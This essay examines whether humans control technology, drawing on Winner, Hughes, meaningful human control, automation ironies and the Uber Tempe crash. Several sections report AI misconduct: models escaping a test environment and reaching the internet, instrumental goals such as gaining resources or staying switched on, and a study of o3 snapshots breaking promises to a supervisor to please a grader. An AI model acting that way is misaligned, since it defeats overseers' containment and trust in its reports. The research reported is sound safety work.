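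Hughes accepted that large systems become hard to change. As a system grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, investors and laws, and the people involved have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. He called this momentum and insisted that it wasn't autonomy. On his account, society can shape a system more easily when it is young, and the system has more influence on society as it matures. Even a mature system can change course if enough pressure comes from several sides. For example, American carmakers started to build smaller cars in the 1970s after an oil embargo, higher petrol prices and new laws.

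In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg agrees with the pessimists that tools are not neutral and that people who keep choosing them make "many other unwitting choices" as well, but he rejects the idea that technology has one fixed essence. He complains that the German philosopher Martin Heidegger wrote so abstractly that he couldn't tell electricity from atom bombs. If all technology is the same, people can only try to keep it out of certain parts of life. Feenberg thinks they can also change how engineers build it.

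In other work he gives the example of American steamboat boilers, which often exploded in the early nineteenth century, killing or injuring thousands of people. Makers knew how to build safer boilers, but these cost more. In 1852 Congress imposed effective safety rules, and after that a boiler had to be safe to count as properly made. Nobody now thinks thicker walls and safety valves sacrifice efficiency.

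Feenberg hopes for more democratic choices of this kind. The boiler case shows that they are possible but can be slow, since people had been calling for rules for more than thirty years.

### What would tell the views apart

Both sides can explain almost any outcome after the event. Winner's followers can attribute a technology's spread to its imperatives, and its failure to a more efficient technique that replaced it. Hughes's followers can explain either outcome by pointing to the people who promoted or rejected the technology.

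Winner himself proposed a test, which was to measure how much of the American federal budget, or of consumer spending, goes to ends that people chose independently and how much goes to ends that large organisations created for their own sake. He didn't carry it out, and it would be very difficult because most spending serves both kinds of ends. For example, a power station built after an advertising campaign for electric heating still keeps people warm.

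Looking at cases where a technology conflicts with people's purposes may be more useful. If people control technology, they should sometimes stop or redirect a development for reasons outside the technology itself, even when they lose something by doing so, and the change should last. If Winner is right, they will mostly make technical repairs that let the development continue, and will adjust their aims or standards when those get in the way.

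### The AI industry in 2026

Such a conflict arose recently in the AI industry. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

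Then, on 20 September, a model in training found a flaw in the network settings and got limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI resumed this work on 1 October. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the models now train on a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet.

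A defender of the constraint account can point out that people stopped some of the world's most valuable machines because they could not rely on the machines to stay where they were put. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors as a result. OpenAI also changed how it trains its models and intends to keep them off the internet until better safeguards justify a change. These decisions don't fit Ellul's strongest statements, in which human beings no longer choose anything.

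Winner's followers would notice how short the September pause was. When OpenAI announced the earlier pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic was stopping, and that the industry preferred the word "pacing". The September pause ended with technical repairs, and the aim of building more capable models stayed the same. The repairs are also a good example of means that need further means, because the systems that contain the models needed other systems to test them. OpenAI set AI agents to look for holes in its barriers, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection to the outside.

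There is also a hint of reverse adaptation in a proposal OpenAI's leaders made at the end of November, that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that they would base these limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The limits are so far only a proposal, but if companies came to treat a low enough capability score as safety itself, they would be repeating what the schools did with entrance tests.

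Competition may explain more of this than technology does. OpenAI says it made its safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and it wants shared rules so that careful companies don't lose out. A company in that position can want to slow down but be afraid to. Hughes would call this momentum, and a rule that binds everyone could remedy it. Winner would ask who writes the rule, since he expected large organisations to influence the bodies that regulate them. Pressure has also come from outside the industry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI for allegedly putting growth and rapid development before safety, and that the company has agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work.

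Surveys have found for several years that far more Americans are concerned than excited about the spread of AI, though it is less clear how much influence the public has. For Winner, such concern is to be expected when most people encounter a technology only as consumers of the finished product, with no part in deciding what it should be. But being worried about AI doesn't show what people would give up for slower progress. Nor does a slow political response show that a technology is beyond human control, since Congress took decades to act on boilers that were killing people but eventually did.

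Public worry would also make sense if a few people at a few companies were deliberately steering AI in a direction that many others dislike, a possibility that neither side emphasises. AI would then be under human control, though not the control of most of the people it affects.

Eleven days is too short to settle the matter, but a procedure OpenAI has described could provide better evidence. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, that developers should have to document the safety of any large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Eventually, a developer will probably fail to make a convincing case for a run that has already cost a great deal of money. If it abandons the run, a human norm will have stopped something technically possible and commercially attractive, but if it lowers its standard until the run passes,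 that will be reverse adaptation.

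## The view that human control has to be designed in

OpenAI had to build the barriers around its models, search those barriers for holes and repair the ones it found. Some philosophers and engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, think human limits on machines generally take this kind of work. In their view, people keep control of an autonomous machine only if somebody has designed the machine, its surroundings and the jobs around it for that purpose. They call their aim meaningful human control, which means that a system responds to human reasons and people can trace its conduct to someone responsible.

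The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was, so it was unclear what engineers should build or lawyers should require. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aimed to provide that theory.

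They first explain why having a human "in the loop" isn't enough. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but he has no idea whether the attack is justified. Another operator might have good information but control only a minor part of the process, or might never have learned what the machine can do.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. To be responsible, a person must decide in a way that responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man fails the first condition if he sees somebody in trouble in the street and knows he should help but can't make himself go outside. Someone acting on values instilled by brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the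 means by which people decide and act, so they apply both conditions to the people and the machine together.

The first condition becomes tracking, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. They define "respond" using a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, based on what would have happened if the facts had been different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to do this perfectly, but most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. The program was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

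The program was reliable on pictures like the ones it had learned from, but it wasn't tracking wolves. Tracking is therefore a stricter requirement than reliability under stated conditions, but it doesn't demand perfection. Somebody has to decide how much responsiveness is enough for the purpose.

A machine can override its operator and remain under human control if it responds to the reasons of its designers or of the legislators who made the rules. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, the weapon is under her control and she is guilty of the attack.

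The second condition, tracing, takes its name from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink. For a machine to meet this condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

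The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained them properly. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though no one intends to misuse it.

This case is awkward for Johnson's claim that if nobody is responsible for a machine, people have decided it should be so, because neither the programmers nor the commanders made that decision. Johnson could answer that somebody decided to deploy the weapon without checking who understood it. But then the limit on the weapon would have existed only if someone had thought to create it, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven maintain.

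In an automated car, tracking requires the software to obey the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but not its owner's preferences about when to stop at a red light. If the car can't deal safely with cyclists, engineers can improve it, or a city can give automated vehicles a separate lane without cyclists. Tracing requires someone who understands the car and accepts responsibility for what it does. If the manufacturer wants that person to be the driver, it needs evidence that ordinary drivers are able and willing to do what it expects of them, not just an instruction in the owner's manual to stay alert. Drivers may also need new training and a new kind of licence.

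### Four properties for engineers

An engineer can't do much with an instruction to "track moral reasons". Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, therefore propose four properties that a design team can work on:

1. The system has an explicit moral operating domain. An ordinary operating domain covers where a machine can work, and this one also covers where it ought to. Engineers have to find out which values are at stake for the people affected, write the boundaries down, and build in barriers such as geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area.
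2. The humans and the machine have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other. A driver who thinks the car is steering, in a car whose software is set to leave the steering to her, is in danger. Engineers have to decide what each side needs to represent, for example whether the car needs only a pedestrian's position and path or also her age and likely intentions.
3. People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. Engineers have to check this against what is known about human attention and reaction times.
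4. Explicit links connect what the machine does with human decisions. Whoever makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and after an accident investigators should be able to work back to that decision. Engineers have to log such decisions, including the ones about design.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the moral boundaries in the first property will stay unclear, because people disagree about values and can't measure them, and that the fourth property requires more than the original tracing condition did. The third property is the easiest to test, and they warn that without it the human is merely a scapegoat. It rules out, for instance, a car that waits until the last second to warn its driver, and a manager who has the final say on hiring but only signs off on the software's recommendations.

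One of their scenarios is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself, an ability its maker emphasises in advertising. The driver must still watch the road the entire time, but the car doesn't monitor whether she does. Much of human control over machines depends on a supervisor like her.

### The tasks that automation leaves over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why human supervisors are a weak safeguard. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers controlled the process and people were expected to step in when something went wrong. Because designers considered operators unreliable, they automated as much as they could, but they left these same operators "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate."

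The tasks left to operators are mostly monitoring the process and taking over in an emergency, and automation makes people worse at both. Physical skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. He takes over when the process is already behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but someone responding to an alarm may have only seconds.

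Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

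If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator can't check those decisions one by one as they happen. At most, he can judge in a general way whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why anyone should trust it to assess the computer.

Bainbridge proposed several remedies, which are expensive. Operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. The computer could work slowly enough for a person to follow, even if that is less efficient. Where failures happen within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. She suspected that the most successful automated systems would need the greatest investment in training, because their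 operators would get the least practice.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to supervise it. The table shows the last six seconds before the impact, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

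| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her, but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Tracks her without predicting her path | Still looking down, though an attentive driver could now see Herzberg |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and suppresses hard braking for one second | Still looking down |
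| About 1 | Still suppressing hard braking | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Has not braked hard | Starts to steer left |

The software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and each time it treated her as a new object with no past movement. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had sometimes encountered people crossing mid-block, and its training covered such cases. People at Uber knew a relevant fact about the road that their software could not respond to, so the car failed the tracking condition.

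The designers suppressed hard braking for one second to avoid sudden stops for false alarms and to give the operator time to act. If the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to make the impact less severe. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car, because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. Later tests suggested that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

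As a result, much depended on Vasquez. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB found that Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The agency called this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails, and observed that humans are "very poor" at such monitoring. As a car becomes more reliable, the company is more willing to put it on the road, but the operator becomes worse at catching its mistakes.

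But the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and in 2020 they charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a work message on another phone, and that with one person in the car an accident was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that her one job was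 to keep her eyes on the road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal comment on the case, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in that situation.

### The operator as crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) begins with this crash. The term describes an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controls, and so protects the technology the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Reporters and official inquiries may shift blame to the operator in this way without anyone planning to.

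Her fullest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps that would have cooled the core. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks and ordered valve tests that cut corners. Elish objects to treating the operators' actions as the whole explanation, though she does not deny that they made the accident worse.

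Elish's claim fits Three Mile Island better than Tempe. The Pennsylvania operators were trying to do their job with misleading instruments. Vasquez had a clear view of a lit road and, according to investigators, did not watch it for much of the trip. It seems fair to blame her for that. Elish's argument does explain why the blame stopped with Vasquez, even though Uber had removed the second operator, switched off Volvo's automatic braking and ignored its own recordings.

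### How many errors people catch

Experiments give a more mixed picture of human supervisors than these accidents do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites two studies showing what psychologists call automation bias. In the first, from 1999, flight crews followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made themselves. In the second, from 2020, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

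The strength of automation bias seems to depend on who is taking part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks like those in their own work, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias or none. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals defer to a machine. The findings on experts are less reassuring about test drivers, whose difficulty is staying alert for hours rather than judging one case at a time.

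When a supervisor knows that a machine is usually right, agreeing with it is usually a good strategy, and checking every answer takes a lot of work to find few errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged the answers of an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, correct. The researchers tried several ways of helping them and concluded that giving useful help is far from simple.

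*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records who introduced and who caught each error when a human and a team of AI agents ran X-ray experiments together. One agent, Team Lead, introduced 45% to 61% of all errors in each of three experiments and caught many of its own. The human detected 12% of the errors made by the other agents in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Leaving aside errors caught by whoever made them, the human and Team Lead each made 18% of all corrections in the first experiment, but in the second the human made 8% and Team Lead 25%.

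These rates are low if the human is meant to be the main safeguard. They come from only three experiments and exclude any errors that nobody noticed. Some of the human's catches were valuable, however. The human saw that the measurements had drifted towards one structure in the sample at the expense of another, and that the positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid although the agents' settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm. Noticing such problems is close to the general kind of judgement that Bainbridge thought a monitor could still make. The agents then found and corrected the causes. The human did little of the repair work, making a single fix in the first experiment.

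Organisations can make human review of a machine's judgements more likely to work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several known measures, such as having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, limiting reviewers' workload, and auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed. All of these slow the work down, which is a serious drawback when the machine was used for speed.

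### Control away from the screen

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they never expected the person at the screen to provide all the control. On their account, a system can be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it, as long as it responds to the reasons of people elsewhere in the chain and at least one of them understands it and accepts responsibility. Schraagen and Wood defend weapons with limits set in advance on similar grounds.

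Uber's changes after the crash support this reply. It left Volvo's braking system on, stopped suppressing emergency braking and changed the software to allow for people crossing mid-block. It also put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert operators who look away for several seconds and notify a supervisor. Managers and engineers could have done most of this before March 2018. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes the related point that the supervisor's work has to be designed, like any other job.

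But institutions can also neglect their part, and having a human present can encourage them to. Arizona's rules at the time required a company to give the state a written statement that its car could bring itself to a safe condition if its system failed, but only if the company was testing the car with nobody inside. Uber also had no safety division. Moving control from the operator to the organisation helps only if someone in the organisation has the time, knowledge and authority to use it. CASSIS's *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, which summarises an article by the philosopher Scott Robbins, therefore considers whether designers, operators, governments and the people subject to a system each have the control they need.

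AI agents make the need to design in human control more pressing. Most existing models of oversight assume that software gives a person an answer to accept or reject. An agent acts, however, and someone supervising many agents may see the harm only after it has happened. It may also be hard to find anyone who understands what a large learning system can do well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, a system that nobody understands this well is not under meaningful human control. This is a reason to restrict the system, but it doesn't show that anyone will.

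Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the concept has remained vague and contested in law. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks part of the trouble is that people call for human control without stating what it is for. Davidovic distinguishes five purposes, which require different arrangements:

- If the purpose is safety, evidence about what reduces accidents should determine where the human goes, or whether there should be one at all.
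- If it is responsibility, a clear assignment matters most, even a somewhat arbitrary one.
- If it is dignity, as for those who think it degrading for a machine to kill a person, a human has to make the final decision.
- If it is democratic consent, the people whom a system judges must understand it well enough to challenge the result.
- If it is public trust in an institution, the appearance of control may be sufficient.

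Uber put Vasquez in the car for safety, but one bored person was badly suited to that purpose. After the crash, she served a different purpose, which was to bear responsibility, because she was the one person prosecutors could easily charge. Davidovic suggests that some companies might keep a backup driver to reassure pedestrians, even if the driver made no difference to safety. Such a driver would have little to do until something went wrong, and would then be the obvious person to blame.

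## Whose purposes does a machine pursue?

A goal that people give a machine can do little to restrain it, even though purpose seems the most secure of the limits in the constraint account because people always build machines for something. Two computing pioneers argued about this in the journal *Science* in 1960, and people who write about AI still disagree along much the same lines.

### Wiener and Samuel

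Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In his time, computers were moving quickly into industry. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004).

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and will therefore always remain under human control. His evidence was a kind of checkers program that gave numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it reviewed past games and worked out which weights would have matched the wins better than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours of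 play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener thought the speed of such machines made them dangerous, because a machine could finish acting before people understood what it was doing. In one of his examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine learns nuclear strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

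Wiener compared these machines to the magic in old stories, which always grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then arrives to say that the son has died in the machinery and that the company is sending £200. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

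Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

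This is a fair description of Samuel's own program. He chose the goal of winning, the factors and the method for adjusting the weights, and the program would never have switched to another game. But it is a weak answer to the bottle factory example. The factory has no will either, and its owner goes bankrupt because it follows his instruction and makes bottles he can't sell. Samuel was writing about where a machine's purposes come from, and Wiener mostly about whether people have given it the right ones, so both could be right on this point.

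Wiener and Samuel did disagree about obedience. Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible, and suggested that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. Samuel argued that anyone who believed this of a machine had to either believe in magic or deny that human beings have wills. Samuel doesn't seem to have changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called an earlier paper of Wiener's level-headed on the whole and noted that in it, unlike in the 1960 article, Wiener saw no great harm in the development of computers.

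### Goals and sub-goals

A philosophical version of Samuel's position appeared in 2021. Unlike him, Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, is willing to call some machines agents, in a minimal sense. But Popa agrees with him that their overall goals come from people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine can be autonomous simply by running without human intervention. It can also be autonomous in a stronger sense, by adjusting what it does to reach a goal in changing circumstances. Only this stronger kind raises the question of agency.
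2. On a definition that Popa borrows from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, a minimal agent is something distinct from its surroundings that acts in them by itself, according to a goal or norm.
3. An animal's goals, such as survival and reproduction, come from its biology. A machine's goals come from the people who research, design and approve it. Even if engineers made artificial organisms that reproduced, the explanation would lie in the project's goals. Perhaps breeding was cheaper than making each generation from scratch.
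4. A machine may also set goals for itself, but these are sub-goals, which help it reach the goals that people set.
5. Anyone judging what a machine has done therefore has to consider the human goals behind it and the background norms that it should not undermine.

Popa applies this to two of Matthias's cases. When the learning rover falls into a hole on Mars, it fails at its goal of exploring the planet. The designers should equip the next rover with better sensors or send another machine to help it out, and Popa expects that they would accept responsibility for the fall. The toy robot that runs into a child, however, did nothing wrong if judged by its goal alone, because running around the flat was part of entertaining the child. Its behaviour counts as a fault only under the background norm that toys shouldn't injure children.

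Popa's own example is software that monitors people's mental health. It learns from what a user tells it and suggests a helpline when it detects warning signs. When the signs are unclear, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. Examining the program's inner workings wouldn't show whether this is a fault, but it makes sense if the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Suppose instead that the software classifies a user as recovered too early, recommends nothing further, and the user falls ill again. Popa thinks Matthias would hold the software responsible, though Matthias's actual view was that nobody could be held responsible. For Popa, the software has failed at its task, and the designers are responsible, perhaps along with the doctors who thought it suitable for this patient.

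Popa draws on Grodzinsky and colleagues, who argued against Floridi and Sanders that a designer's intentions constrain a program even when a description of it leaves the designer out. This is plainly true of a program with fixed instructions. If a program can rewrite its instructions, the designer's intentions affect its behaviour only through whatever guides the rewriting, so they constrain it much less. The designer may still be responsible for releasing it.

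Popa argues convincingly that an engineer who can't follow a learning system's calculations can still judge it by comparing what it did with what people wanted from it, provided those people have been open about their goals. If a company secretly pursues some other goal, Popa wants regulators to notice the discrepancy and hold the company to account.

But a standard for judging a machine does not by itself limit what the machine does. The monitor that missed a relapse fell short of its designers' goal, and having that goal did not prevent the failure. Popa's claim is about what agency in machines consists of, and Popa accepts that it leaves open the practical questions of whether a system achieves its goal effectively and whether people chose the right goal.

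### Four purposes in one machine

In practice, a machine involves at least four purposes, and these can differ. Samuel and Popa both write as if people put only one purpose into it.

Suppose the makers of the mental-health monitor want people in distress to get help in time. They can't write this intended purpose directly into software, so they give the software a specified purpose, which is to maximise the number of users who tap on a helpline number. During training, alerts sent late at night get more taps, so the software comes to send most of its alerts then, whatever state users are in. This is its learned purpose, where "purpose" need only mean the result that best predicts what the software will do in a new situation. The user's purpose may be different again, such as getting reassurance or a record to show an employer.

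All four purposes have a human origin in some sense, even the learned one, since people chose the training. When the four agree, Samuel's picture of the machine fits well. Wiener's bottle factory shows what can happen when the intended and specified purposes differ.

Suppose the owner wants profit but gives the controller one point for every bottle it makes. A bottle costs 12 cents to make and sells for 20 cents, and customers buy at most 50,000 a day.

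| Bottles made per day | Controller's score | Sales income | Production cost | Owner's daily result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 25,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 profit |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 profit |
| 75,000 | 75,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 profit |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 loss |

If the factory can make 100,000 bottles a day, the controller will make 100,000. After 180 days the owner has 9 million unsold bottles and has lost $360,000, when he could have made $720,000. But the score and the profit rise together up to 50,000 bottles a day, so an owner who first tried the controller in a smaller factory would have seen nothing wrong with it.

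The owner might try to fix the score by giving a point for each bottle sold. If the controller also sets the price, and halving the price doubles sales, it will sell 100,000 bottles at 10 cents each. These bring in $10,000 but cost $12,000, so he loses as much as before. Scoring profit would solve this problem, but the controller might then skip safety inspections to raise its score, unless the score also counted those.

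Engineers make several kinds of mistake of this sort, according to a classification by Pan and colleagues reported in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025). A score can count the right things but give them the wrong weights. It can count something other than what people care about, as the owner's did with bottles. Or it can measure the right thing over too narrow a range, such as profits in only one part of the business.

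Even a correct score doesn't guarantee that training will produce the purpose people specified. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right through the level rather than to seek the coin. The program remained good at getting through levels, which makes this kind of error harder to notice than a breakdown.

### Sub-goals that nobody specified

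A machine with a long task also needs intermediate steps. AI safety researchers worry about a few that would be useful for almost any task, such as getting money or computing power, gaining influence and staying switched on. They call these instrumental goals. Samuel would have called them subsidiary intentions, and Popa would call them sub-goals. Fourie uses Aristotle's philosophy to explain where they come from.

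Aristotle held that natural things contain the source of their own characteristic changes, as an acorn does when it grows into an oak. An artefact gets its purpose from outside. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, but wood has no natural tendency to become something to sleep on. Once a carpenter sets out to make a bed, it has to be stable, roughly level and the right size. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, meaning that these requirements hold only if there is to be a bed, and nothing obliges anyone to make one.

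Fourie regards AI systems as artefacts of the same kind, only far more complicated. Developers impose ends on them through training. Deploying companies, surrounding institutions and users impose others, and these ends may conflict. An end that takes a long time to reach makes some enabling conditions necessary, whether or not anyone asked for them. For example, if training rewards long-range planning and the system then has to work where resources are scarce, it can need to acquire more of them to complete its task.

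Other behaviour comes from coincidence. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money and repays him. Similarly, two companies' AI systems may interact in a way that neither company planned.

Fourie concludes that people can't remove instrumental goals the way they would fix a software bug, and should manage them instead. People could restrict the actions available to a system or shorten its planning horizon, since a machine with an hour to finish a job has little use for extra money.

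"Necessity" is probably too strong a word for most instrumental goals. A house needs walls, but the builder can use timber instead of brick. A robot vacuum might clean slightly faster with more computing power, but it can do without. How useful an instrumental goal is depends a good deal on what people permit and how they set the task, so Fourie's practical advice is more promising than the word "necessity" suggests.

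Fourie's remark that nothing inside an artefact keeps it to the function its makers intended is harder to reconcile with the constraint account. A horse can't turn into a cow, because its own nature directs how it develops, but a bed can also be used as a barricade. On this view, a machine's ends are entirely human, but because they come from outside, they don't by themselves keep the machine to its intended function.

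Samuel could reply that the programmer still specifies how the machine gets from its goal to its sub-goals. That was true of his checkers program, but it is much less true of a large language model, whose developers set up a training process and then have to investigate what the model has learned.

### Pleasing the grader

Developers often specify what they want from a language model through a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs during training. Training strengthens whatever earned a high score. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that has learned to do what they intend behaves the same as one that has learned to get high scores. The two models are like two controllers in the small bottle factory, one pursuing profit and the other pursuing bottles.

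Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, then trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, these documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. For another copy, they swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders insist on.

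The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding task that they could not finish without it. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late snapshot's honesty therefore depended far more on what it had learned about the grader than the early snapshot's did.

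Højmark and colleagues avoided telling the models in the prompt what the grader wanted, because they thought a capable model might recognise this as a test and do what it believed the testers wanted. They also checked their method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users.

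They ran a similar experiment on matters of style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. In this experiment, the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an imaginary European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots followed the grader more. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, the results changed much less between snapshots. So training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders rather than to authority in general.

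These results apply only to the tasks in the experiments. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. The researchers also set up the conflicts themselves, and the snapshots were not the finished product OpenAI released.

Still, the promise experiment comes close to testing whether a purpose that comes from people constrains a machine. People build graders to get the behaviour they want, so Popa could say that even a model that pleases its grader got its goal from people. But in the first set of documents the leadership wanted honesty, and the model broke its promise anyway.

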